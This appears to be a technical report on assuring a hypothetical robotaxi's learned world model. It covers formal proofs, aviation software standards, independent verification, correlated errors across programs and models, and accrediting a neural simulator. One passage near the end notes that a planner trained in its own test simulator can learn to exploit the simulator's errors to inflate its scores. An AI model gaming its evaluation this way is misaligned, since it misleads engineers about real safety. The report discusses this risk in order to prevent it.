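Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that a model with one image per state leaves out the changes in conditions that make cameras hard to verify. They kept extra inputs but tied each to a physical quantity with a stated range, such as lighting. They tested an emergency-braking system that used 32 × 32 pixel colour images, with starting distances of up to 60 metres and starting speeds of up to 30 m/s.

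After 550 hours on a graphics processor, the verification had proved 4,677 of 10,000 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. Most of the collisions are weak evidence against the controller, because even full braking cannot stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting region.

A more accurate network was also harder to verify. In about 10 hours of computing, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells when a conventional convolutional network estimated the distance. They verified only 10 with a larger network whose distance errors were less than half as large and which used attention, a mechanism common in current driving models. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their world model to the camera it replaces.

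### How far these tasks are from a city street

Geng and colleagues' braking proof covers a 40-centimetre range of starting distances and a 0.4 m/s range of speeds, with one car ahead. The proof divides these ranges into cells, each of which took about half an hour to check on one processor core. Covering distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 50 km/h at the same resolution would take 8.4 million cells and about 4.5 million core-hours. A single pedestrian adds two position variables and two velocity variables. With only 100 values for each, the number of cells grows by a factor of 100 million. Coarser cells, as used by Akinwande and colleagues, reduce the number needed, but it still multiplies with each added variable.

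Geng and colleagues write that their image network performs poorly with cluttered backgrounds, several moving objects and large changes in lighting, all of which are normal in a city. The main obstacle, which faster computers would not remove, is that all four of their tasks have known equations of motion and a state of two to four numbers. The robotaxi's world model must itself predict motion, including that of people, for whom no such equations exist. A proof about the robotaxi's choice of manoeuvre would also have to follow 64 rollouts through 30 steps each, with the bounds widening at every step.

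Proof is more promising for parts of the car that have only a few physical inputs. A learned model of the robotaxi's braking, with speed, slope and road wetness as inputs, is closer in scale to ACAS Xu, and engineers can compare it with the laws of motion. Engineers can also enforce some physical limits without proving anything about the network. For example, the program can cap predicted walking speeds at 12 metres a second, and a reviewer can check that line of code in the ordinary way.

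### Which Level A objectives the maker can meet

The table groups the main verification objectives and applies them separately to the program and to what the network has learned.

| What Level A asks for | Program that runs the network | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, consistent and verifiable requirements | As written | As written for named quantities and limits, no method for the rest |
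| Design and code that comply with the requirements | As written | Another method: tests and proofs on the frozen network in place of line-by-line review |
| Traceability to requirements | As written | Another method for the data sets, none for individual weights |
| An executable program that meets its requirements | As written | Another method: held-out tests in each region of the operational design domain |
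| Robustness to abnormal inputs | As written | Another method: searches for damaging inputs, with proof over small ranges |
| Compatibility with the target computer | As written | Another method: comparing the installed network's outputs with those of the trained one |
| Structural coverage, including MC/DC | As written | No method |

Where the table lists another method, the maker can at least argue to an authority that the evidence is equivalent. The argument is strongest for comparing the installed network with the trained one, because engineers can run both on the same inputs. It is much weaker for held-out tests, because even 750,000 balanced recordings would support a limit of only one loss in 10,000 for each pair of conditions, and no authority has agreed what limit would be enough for Level A.

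The lack of methods for tracing weights to requirements and measuring coverage is a more serious problem, because flight-software engineers rely on traceability and coverage to find functions that nobody asked for. If the robotaxi's model has learned that lanes beside white vans are usually empty, the maker will probably discover this only if its test plan separates white vans from other vehicles or an engineer thinks to write a property about them.

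## Making verification independent of development

Where DO-178C requires independence, the aim is to stop one misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification, according to LDRA's summary of a discussion paper in DO-248C. For example, an engineer who did not train the robotaxi's model may think to test it on white vans when the people who trained it would not. The robotaxi's maker can set up independent verification within months. But two people working separately can still make the same mistake, and this is more likely if everything they know about the street comes from the same recordings.

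### Who has to be independent

Below Level B, only quality assurance needs independence. Level B also requires it for 13 verification objectives, which Holloway and Graydon list. Six are checks that the high-level and low-level requirements comply with the level above, are accurate and consistent, and contain accurate algorithms. Two are checks of the source code and the executable program against the low-level requirements, two concern data files, and three concern coverage. Level A requires independence for 12 more, including checks on the architecture, test procedures and test results.

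A learned component at Level C, the highest level in the draft aviation standard, could therefore meet DO-178C's own objectives even if its developers did all the verification themselves.

The independent person can be a colleague, since LDRA notes that DO-178C does not require a separate company or even a separate reporting line. The programmer may also write the tests for high-level requirements, because several people usually work on those requirements together. The rule for data files is stricter. Someone other than the file's creator must verify it, and another independent reviewer must confirm that the verification was done properly. If an authority treated the robotaxi's weights as such a file, the verifier could confirm that the weights came from the right training run, but could not judge by reading them whether they were correct.

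A tool can replace the second person if it does an equivalent job. For the robotaxi, a short program could check that no predicted pedestrian moves faster than 12 metres a second. A second neural network that checks the first one's predictions is much less convincing. If nobody reviewed its results, the maker would have to qualify it, which would raise the same problems as verifying the world model.

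Unlike independent verifiers, quality assurance staff check compliance with the plans and usually do not judge whether the code is right. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* gives two typical findings: a software change with no matching change to the requirements, and different parts of the organisation using different versions of a tool. The handbook advises against having quality assurance staff report to engineering managers, so that engineers cannot overrule them. The authority's reviewers come from outside the company, though the FAA delegated much of that role to Boeing for the 737 MAX.

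### What a second person catches

If the programmer of the spoiler function misreads "both main legs carrying weight" as "either main leg", tests by the same programmer will probably confirm the mistake. A different person who writes tests from the requirement will expect the spoilers to stay down with weight on one leg, and the program will fail that test. The tester will also notice if the programmer forgot the wheel-speed condition.

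Engineers who train a network don't translate requirements into the rules that produce its predictions, so there is no misreading of a requirement to catch at that step. But they can still make mistakes when they write labelling instructions, choose recordings, divide them into training and test sets, or program the score. A second engineer might notice that recordings of the same junction appear in both sets, or that the scoring program skips every frame for which the model gave no output. Either mistake can make a bad model look good, so these checks are useful even though they don't directly show what the network has learned.

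### Separate teams and sealed test sets

ISO 26262 grades the independence of its main reviews from I0 to I3. At I1, the reviewer must be someone other than the author. At I2, the reviewer must come from a different team and have a different direct manager. At I3, the reviewer must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The overall safety assessment requires I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. The robotaxi's model is at ASIL D, so its assessor must be more organisationally independent than DO-178C requires of a verifier at Level A, but may still work for the same company.

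For a learned model, the verification team should also keep a sealed test set. The team collects and labels its own recordings, hides them from the developers, and runs the frozen model on them. The developers learn only whether the model passed. Flight programmers can safely see their tests in advance because reviewers would notice code written just to pass them. A network can fit its test recordings without learning anything that applies elsewhere, and reviewers could not see this in the weights.

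A sealed set becomes less useful each time the developers get a result from it. Suppose the model must lose no pedestrian in 300 recordings of rain at dusk. A model that loses a pedestrian in 1% of such recordings would pass this test about 5% of the time. If the developers submit 20 retrained versions that are no better, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The maker should therefore fix the number of attempts in the verification plan and have quality assurance log each one. If the developers need to see the failed recordings to repair the model, the verification team has to replace those recordings.

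Even a properly sealed test set can have the same gaps as the developers' data. Suppose labellers are told to mark a pedestrian only when the car's camera shows one. A child who walks behind a van then has no label until the child reappears. The developers train on such labels, and the verification team follows the same instructions, even though it drove different streets with a different car. If a three-second recording ends before the child reappears, both teams will score a prediction of empty space behind the van as fully correct.

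Automatic labels can cause the same problem. If both teams use one large pretrained network to label their recordings, any type of cyclist it never detects will go unlabeled in both the training data and the test data. A shared simulator can also hide errors. LDRA describes a similar problem in conventional engineering, where code generated from a design model matches the model's version of the world but not the real world. It recommends extra verification against the requirements, but many of those requirements do not exist for the robotaxi.

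### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of whether people who work separately make independent errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* examined a method in which several teams each write a version of the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. Some engineers also wanted to test software by running two such versions on huge numbers of inputs and treating every output on which the versions agreed as correct. The robotaxi's maker would be doing much the same if it checked one world model against another.

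In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. Before acceptance, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran a million tests on all 27 programs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

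Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and in two of those tests eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

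Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the programs used. In another shared fault, programmers checking whether three points lay on a straight line overlooked one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for these mistakes. Programmers at both universities made them, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several shared faults. A second reader of the specification might well have missed these faults too.

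The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates. Supporters of the voting method also criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent correlated failures.

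A 2026 repetition with AI coding agents makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five agent systems running 23 models. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with a prediction of 115. Many programs had used the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in different languages also failed together. Of 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

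Redundancy still helped. Single programs averaged 387 failures in the million tests, while groups of three that took a majority vote averaged 131. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The groups that failed at least once averaged about 416 failures, and the other 20 single programs that failed averaged about 406. Voting masked faults that only one program had, but it had little effect on faults that several programs shared.

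### Two checkers who each miss 1%

These experiments compared programs with each other, not a developer with a verifier, but the arithmetic is the same. For two checkers A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose two checkers, A and B, each miss 1% of faults. If they are independent, B is no more likely to miss a fault that A missed than any other fault, so the chance that both miss a fault is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If B misses half of the faults that A misses, the chance is 0.01 × 0.5, or 50 in 10,000.

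| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Chance that both miss | Faults left in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 |

In the 50% case, making B more careful may not reduce the number of faults that both checkers miss. If B learns to catch every fault that A catches, B's miss rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but both checkers still miss the same 50 faults. A third checker who uses the same recordings may miss them too.

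The maker can estimate how often the two teams miss the same faults by planting known ones, such as wrong labels or corrupted weights, and recording which ones each team finds. This takes many planted faults, because the estimate depends on the few that are missed. A team that misses 1% of 2,000 planted faults misses about 20. If the other team also misses 10 of those, the true overlap could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The estimate is also probably too optimistic, because it covers only faults that somebody thought to plant.

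### How often learned models share errors

Researchers have measured overlap in errors directly in language models, which are easy to compare because they can all answer the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, particularly if they had the same developer or architecture, and that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

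Taking a vote among many models does not necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority did not always choose that answer.

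*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined how well models judge whether claims are true. A second model's verdict exposed only one-third to two-fifths of the better model's mistakes. If the robotaxi's two checkers shared errors to that extent, they would together miss 0.6% to 0.67% of faults. Choosing the second model from a different family hardly helped, and the data ruled out a reduction in shared error of more than 1.8 percentage points.

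A world model predicts motion rather than answering questions, so these percentages may not apply to it, but there is evidence from closer fields. Li, Sarna and Lin, two of whom work for the insurer Munich Re, found a substantial risk of simultaneous errors when models shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model (*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, 2025). For driving, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found correlated errors even among simple networks that processed data from the same sensor. The study did not test cameras against lidar or radar, but it warns against assuming that networks are independent just because their data come from different sources.

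### Separating the evidence

The robotaxi's maker therefore needs some evidence that does not depend on the developers' sensors, labels or networks. The costs below are rough estimates for the hypothetical vehicle.

| Step | Shared weakness it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside cameras that see behind parked vans | Whatever the car's own sensors cannot see | Equipment, permits and privacy approval at each site, so only a few sites |
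| Recordings from a city the developers never used | Patterns peculiar to the streets in the training data | A second crew and months of driving |
| A second labelling team with its own instructions | Badly chosen or misread labelling rules | About 10,000 hours for 10,000 three-second recordings, at two minutes per frame |
| Tests on a track with dummy pedestrians | Errors in logs, labels and simulators | About 1,900 hours for 7,500 runs of 15 minutes, roughly a year on one track |
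| A checking model from another family, with no shared pretraining | Errors peculiar to one design or one pretrained network | Another full training run, for a benefit that may be small |

The maker should probably start with the roadside cameras and the second set of labels, because they address the case of the child behind the van. A different sensor on the same roof would not help, since the van blocks a lidar's view as well as a camera's. Roadside cameras at even a few sites would show how often people walk behind parked vans and how soon they reappear. The maker can compare those figures with the model's predictions without relabelling its whole archive.

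In the track tests, the correct answer is known because the testers decide where the dummy goes. But a dummy on a rail does not hesitate or change direction as a real pedestrian might, so these tests are better at checking whether the model keeps track of a hidden pedestrian than whether it predicts what a real one will do. Training a second model is the easiest of the five steps to carry out inside a software company, but the evidence from language models suggests it should come last.

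### Outside checks on vehicle makers in 2025 and 2026

Outside assessors have no stake in the developers' decisions, but many depend on the developers' evidence. In January 2025, Nvidia, which sells driving computers and software to carmakers, announced assessments by two German testing companies. TÜV SÜD had examined Nvidia's engineering processes and vehicle operating system, and TÜV Rheinland had assessed its driving system against UN safety requirements for complex electronics. In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety-case and remote-assistance programmes.

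These auditors can read internal documents and question staff, so they can find a missing step or a weak argument, but they mostly rely on the maker's records for facts about the street. An assessor of the robotaxi should also ask for the labelling instructions, the log of attempts on the sealed test set, and a copy of the frozen model to run on recordings the assessor chose. Most makers of robot arms for the EU market still have no outside assessor.

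Government investigators can demand records that a maker would not publish, but they usually start work after something has gone wrong. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. In Austin, the school district's buses carry their own cameras, and by late November the district had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Five of these happened after Waymo updated its software to correct the behaviour. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

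The school district had no access to Waymo's model, driving logs or safety case, but footage from its bus cameras was enough to show that the update had not fixed the problem. Waymo had no part in choosing what those cameras recorded.

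## Qualifying a world model that is used as a test simulator

Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo's cars making mistakes in traffic. A simulator lets a maker look for such mistakes before releasing software onto the road, if the simulated street reacts to the car as a real one would. Suppose the robotaxi's maker also trains its planner in the larger, off-board world model that it uses for this testing. Aviation's rules for software tools and flight simulators are closer precedents for such a model than its standard for flight-control software.

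### Tools that insert errors and tools that miss them

Aviation engineers use many tools that don't run on the aircraft, such as compilers, code generators and programs that measure coverage. If a tool replaces or shortens a task in DO-178C and nobody verifies its output, the applicant has to qualify it, which means showing that engineers can rely on it. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the standard's publishers, gives the compiler as an example of a tool that needs no qualification, because tests of the finished program check the compiler's output.

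DO-330, a companion document to DO-178C, describes the evidence needed to qualify a tool. The amount of evidence depends on the level of the software and on what an unnoticed fault in the tool could do. The table is based on the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). TQL stands for tool qualification level, and TQL-1 is the strictest.

| What a fault in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
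|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the applicant also cuts back other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, when the applicant cuts back no other checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that turns diagrams into source code for the spoiler function could insert an error, so at Level A it needs TQL-1 unless someone reviews the code. A program that searches the source code for possible divisions by zero can only miss an error, so TQL-5 is enough. If the applicant also uses its results to skip some robustness tests, the program needs TQL-4. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that DO-178C relies on several checks to catch each error, and skipping those tests removes one of them.

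TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. An applicant can meet those 14 without any record of how the developer built the tool.

### The robotaxi's simulator under these rules

A simulator used to train the planner belongs with the tools that can insert an error. It doesn't write the program itself, as a code generator does, but it produces the experience from which training software calculates the planner's weights. If simulated pedestrians always stop at the kerb, for example, the planner can learn to drive past real ones too fast. The simulator would need TQL-1 if the planner were Level A software.

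The maker cannot currently reach TQL-1, because it requires a full set of tool requirements and a structural coverage analysis, which are no easier to provide for this network than for the one in the car. The Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that if one tool can insert an error into the output of another, and nobody checks for it, both need the same level. The software that trained the simulator could then need TQL-1 as well. A more realistic plan is to leave the simulator unqualified, like a compiler, and verify the trained planner without it, on a test track and on roads with a safety driver.

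A simulator used for testing can fail to reveal an error in the car but cannot introduce one. If simulated tests replace only the equivalent track tests, TQL-5 is enough. If the maker also uses the results to shorten another check, such as supervised driving on public roads, the simulator needs TQL-4 at Levels A and B.

The fourteen objectives include checking that the tool does what its users need in the environment where they will run it, which is hard to do for a world model. Engineers can check a coverage tool by counting the covered lines of a short program by hand, but to check a simulated street, they have to know how the people and vehicles on a real street would have reacted.

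The lower qualification levels for testing tools are also based on the assumption that another check may catch what the tool misses. Manufacturers cannot have a crowd of children run in front of a real car, so for some situations the simulator may be the last check before the car is used on public roads. An assessor would be justified in asking for a stricter level than TQL-5 in those cases.

Pothon notes that DO-330 is also meant for use outside aviation, but each industry has to set its own criteria for choosing a tool qualification level. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, has a simpler scheme with three levels of tool confidence. The level depends on whether a tool could cause or hide an error and how likely engineers are to notice it.

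EASA applied the same principle to AI-based tools in its September 2026 conference paper. Such a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The exemption is little help with simulated tests, because to fully verify the results of 100,000 simulated drives, the maker would have to repeat them with a real car and would gain nothing from the simulator.

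### How regulators treat simulation as evidence

EUROCAE's *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* (ED-342, September 2026) describes how a manufacturer of vertical take-off aircraft can replace some or all handling flight tests with piloted simulator flights. This reduces the cost and danger of testing how the aircraft handles during equipment failures, in turbulence and outside its normal flight limits.

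The guidance covers one narrow use and supports compliance with a particular set of EASA requirements. Engineers also normally build flight simulators from equations of motion, whose coefficients they can compare with measurements from real flights. The FAA is similarly specific when an applicant simulates a software design instead of reviewing it. The applicant should list each objective the simulation will satisfy and justify in detail how it does so.

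The EU's rules for driverless vehicles include a credibility assessment for simulators. It examines what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces the target data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what skills its users need, and how well it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions. The assessment sets the limits within which the maker may use the simulator to support approval.

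Much of this applies to a learned simulator. The maker must store every version that produced certification data, trace each result to its version, and document the data used for validation. It must also justify how far it allows simulated results to differ from real ones. If a simulator uses random numbers, engineers must be able to repeat a run exactly. For a video generator, they must save the random numbers and probably use the same type of processor, because rounding can differ between types.

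The maker must also choose enough validation scenarios for the simulator to perform the same way outside them, which is a much harder requirement to meet. In a simulator built on equations, good results at 40 and 50 km/h are a reason to trust the result at 45 km/h. A learned simulator might be accurate with a grey van at both speeds and still be inaccurate with a white one.

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 also require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria, UN News reports. Under the global technical regulation, manufacturers have to combine virtual, track and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A UN workshop on how far virtual tests may replace physical ones left credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unsettled, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

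### A ladder from L0 to L4

None of these procedures was designed for a simulator that is itself a neural network. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a procedure for such simulators. In a conventional simulated test, engineers trust the simulator and examine the driving policy. The paper starts from the premise that a world model that generates new video is as unproven as the policy. When the model predicts a future that never happened, engineers have no recording to compare the prediction with. Simulators that rebuild a recorded scene in three dimensions have less of this problem, because engineers can compare the result with the recording.

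Training on human driving makes this worse. The recordings contain few examples of actions that people rarely take in a given situation, so the model's predictions are least reliable for those actions. A new driving policy may choose them, for example by braking hard beside a van when no pedestrian is visible.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels, and a simulator must clear each one before moving to the next.

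| Level | What the developers must show | What a simulated pass or fail is then worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays coherent | Nothing as safety evidence |
| L1, action-robust | Different commands lead to correspondingly different futures | Still nothing, because those futures may be physically wrong |
| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions match reality in stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator refuses inputs outside them | Valid inside the envelope |
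| L3, failure-attributable | Engineers can detect failures at and beyond the boundary and tell whether the simulator or the policy caused them | Still valid only inside the envelope |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Simulated results correlate with real ones inside the envelope | Counts as assurance evidence |

The robotaxi example shows why L3 is necessary. If the car hits a simulated cyclist, the planner may have driven badly, or the simulator may have made the cyclist appear from nowhere.

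### The better-looking model followed commands less well

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two openly available driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 clips from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, with 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. For each clip, they gave the model a path to follow. A separate network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the generated video.

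| Level | Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| L0 | The same, with more weight on faults in motion | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| L1 | Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| L1 | Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| L1 | Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded position | 8% | 28% |
| L2, in part | Longest time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

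Vista produced more realistic video, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. A manufacturer that chose its simulator by video quality would therefore have picked the worse one for testing a driving policy.

The gap is too large to be explained by errors in the network that estimated the paths, which averaged 0.77 metres on real clips. But the comparison was not entirely even, because the Vista videos came from an earlier benchmark, while the team generated the Epona videos with its own adapter. The two models also differ in design, training data and size. This one pair shows that realism and command-following can diverge, but not how often they do or why.

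Both models passed L1, but L1 is a weak test. It requires only that the simulator do significantly better than chance, which is one in eight. Vista passed even though two-thirds of its videos showed the wrong manoeuvre.

Both were also poor at starting and stopping. This is a serious weakness for the robotaxi because the most important simulated tests end with the car braking for someone. An emergency stop from 50 km/h takes about 2.2 seconds, including 0.2 seconds to react. That is longer than Vista's limit of 1.6 seconds and leaves only one second of Epona's 3.2 seconds for the approach. The limits are also generous because they apply to an average over all clips and the whole rollout, so the car's final position can be much further off than the average.

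Neither model reached L2. The team did not compare the generated motion with measured physical motion or test whether the models could reject unfamiliar inputs. Oefinger and colleagues write that more computing power would not close these gaps. Developers need reliable detectors for unfamiliar inputs, records of real failures, and real tests to compare with the simulated ones. The team has also not yet shown that the five levels are sufficient or in the right order.

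### Measured agreement for robot arms

Researchers have gathered the kind of evidence L4 requires mostly with robot arms, for which a failed trial usually means only a dropped object. They run several policies on a real robot and in a world model, then compare the success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the main measure as

ρ = Corr(S_real, S_wm)

where S_real and S_wm are the policies' success rates on the robot and in the world model. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of rates lie on a straight line.

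*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. With only six policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.998. The world model received each policy's full action sequence in advance, so the policies never had to react to generated images. *OSCAR* (2026) used a similar method for seven policies over 65 sessions and also found a significant correlation.

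In a driving test, the policy responds to the simulator's images, so one bad image can lead to a wrong action and then more bad images. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight robot policies in this more demanding way. Their ranking closely matched a leaderboard of real-world results, and the tests took only 100 hours of graphics-processor time. Agreement improved with more trials. It can also depend heavily on how the world model is trained. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), the average correlation over four tasks rose from 0.602 to 0.885 when the developers also trained the model on the state of the scene.

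The errors often make a policy look better than it is. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the world models it compared made tasks easier than they were on the real robot, though it had only five real trials for each task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes baseline models that showed failed grasps as successes. Their results fitted the line

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

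so a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The paper's own model reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. The "actual" results came from a conventional simulator, so this is not evidence of agreement with real robots.

Real and simulated success rates can be perfectly correlated despite such a bias. Suppose three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time on a real robot, but 60%, 80% and 100% of the time in a world model. The correlation is 1, yet the best policy never fails in the world model and fails 20% of the time on the robot. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, acknowledges that predicted and real success rates do not always match but considers the results valuable for ranking policies. Ranking helps a developer choose between two releases, but an assessor also has to know whether the better one is safe enough.

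Good agreement on old policies may not carry over to a new one. According to another survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. The number of trials is another limit, because even 90 sessions without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, which would be far too high for robotaxi collisions. In several of these studies, a language model (GPT-4o or GPT-5) judged from the generated video whether the robot had succeeded, so somebody would have to verify that model's output too.

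### What driving companies claim

Public accounts of the best-known driving simulators contain fewer measurements than the robot studies. Waymo built its Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Because Genie 3 learned from a large and varied set of videos, Waymo can simulate events that its fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout, other road users and the weather.

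Waymo says the simulation stays realistic even when the car takes a different route from the recorded one, but it has not published measurements of how closely the simulation matches real driving. It has plenty of data to make that comparison for ordinary streets, since its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver. It has no real drive to compare with the simulated encounter with an elephant. The simulator is therefore hardest to validate for rare events, which are the main reason to use it. Under the EU rules, a maker that relied on an outside model like Genie 3 would also have to explain why it trusts that model's quality.

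Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, offers its GAIA-3 model specifically for evaluating driving systems. James (2025) reports in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that the model has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2. Wayve says simulated tests closely mirrored real driving in early studies, and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests has fallen fivefold. The announcement does not include a correlation, error rate or number of tests. DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project by Wayve and the University of Warwick to validate the use of such models in safety evaluation, could provide these figures.

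In *Simulator realism*, Urtasun (2025) claims a realism score of 99.7% for the simulator of Waabi, the self-driving company that Urtasun founded. An assessor cannot tell from a single percentage whether the remaining 0.3% affects an empty road or the half second before a collision.

A maker can also reduce how much it has to validate by limiting what the learned model does. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes OmniDreams, which generates only the sensor images. A separate simulator, AlpaSim, handles the traffic and physics. If the robotaxi's maker wrote its own braking equations, the learned model could still generate misleading images of the street, but it could not shorten the simulated car's stopping distance.

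### Accrediting the simulator for one use

Accreditation is a formal decision that a simulator is good enough for one stated use. For the robotaxi, that use might be to decide whether a new software release, driving at up to 50 km/h in daylight, stops for a pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked vehicle.

1. Write down the use, the decision that depends on it, and every physical test the maker intends to drop as a result.
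2. Declare the envelope, including weather, speeds, types of parked vehicle, permitted manoeuvres and the longest rollout.
3. Freeze everything that affects a result. Besides the simulator's weights, this includes the type of processor and the software that decides whether the car passed.
4. Command gentle braking, hard braking and swerving in the same scene, and compare the simulated motion with measurements from a track.
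5. Run the same scenarios with the same release in the simulator and on a track with a dummy pedestrian. Some must be hard enough for the real car to hit the dummy.
6. Have someone outside the simulator team compare the results with limits set in advance, using scenarios the team has not seen. Stanford Law School also suggests establishing who can stop deployment if the evidence proves inadequate.

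Step 5 needs the hard scenarios because only real collisions can show how many the simulator misses. The EU's track tests in which another vehicle cuts in already include cases where a collision is unavoidable.

Suppose the real car would collide in a share f of the scenarios. The simulator misses a share m of those collisions and reports a false collision in a share a of the safe scenarios. After a simulated pass, the chance that the real car would collide in that scenario is

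f·m / [f·m + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

If 1% of scenarios would end in a real collision (f), the simulator misses 5% of those collisions (m), and it reports a collision in 10% of safe scenarios (a), then a scenario that passes has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of a real collision, down from 1 in 100. If the simulator misses half of the collisions, the chance after a pass is about 1 in 180. Running the same scenario again adds little, because the simulator will probably miss the same collisions.

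To show with 95% confidence that m is below 1%, the simulator must reproduce every one of about 300 track collisions with the dummy. If a quarter of the track runs end in a collision, the maker needs 1,200 runs, which take 300 hours at 15 minutes each. This is practical for one use, but tests with a dummy cannot show where real pedestrians will walk.

### What would void the accreditation

In aviation, changing a qualified tool or the environment it runs in calls for an analysis of the effects and, for a verification tool, renewed verification or qualification. Retraining the robotaxi's simulator can change any of its predictions, so the maker should then repeat all the paired tests, even if the new version produces better-looking video. A new camera position or scoring program may require repeating only some of them.

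The accreditation can also lapse without any change to the simulator. If a new planner swerves where the old one braked, it may leave the accredited envelope, and results for those manoeuvres no longer count. If the maker trains the planner in the same simulator it uses for testing, the planner can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, which will raise its test scores. The maker should then train and test the planner in different simulators, preferably ones built from separate training data.

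The simulator's accreditation should be suspended as soon as its results contradict what happens on the road. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian under conditions inside the envelope, engineers should recreate the scene in the simulator with the same driving software. If the simulated car stops in time, the maker should stop relying on earlier test passes in similar scenes until it has found out why the results differ.

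## Placing a separately verified monitor around the model

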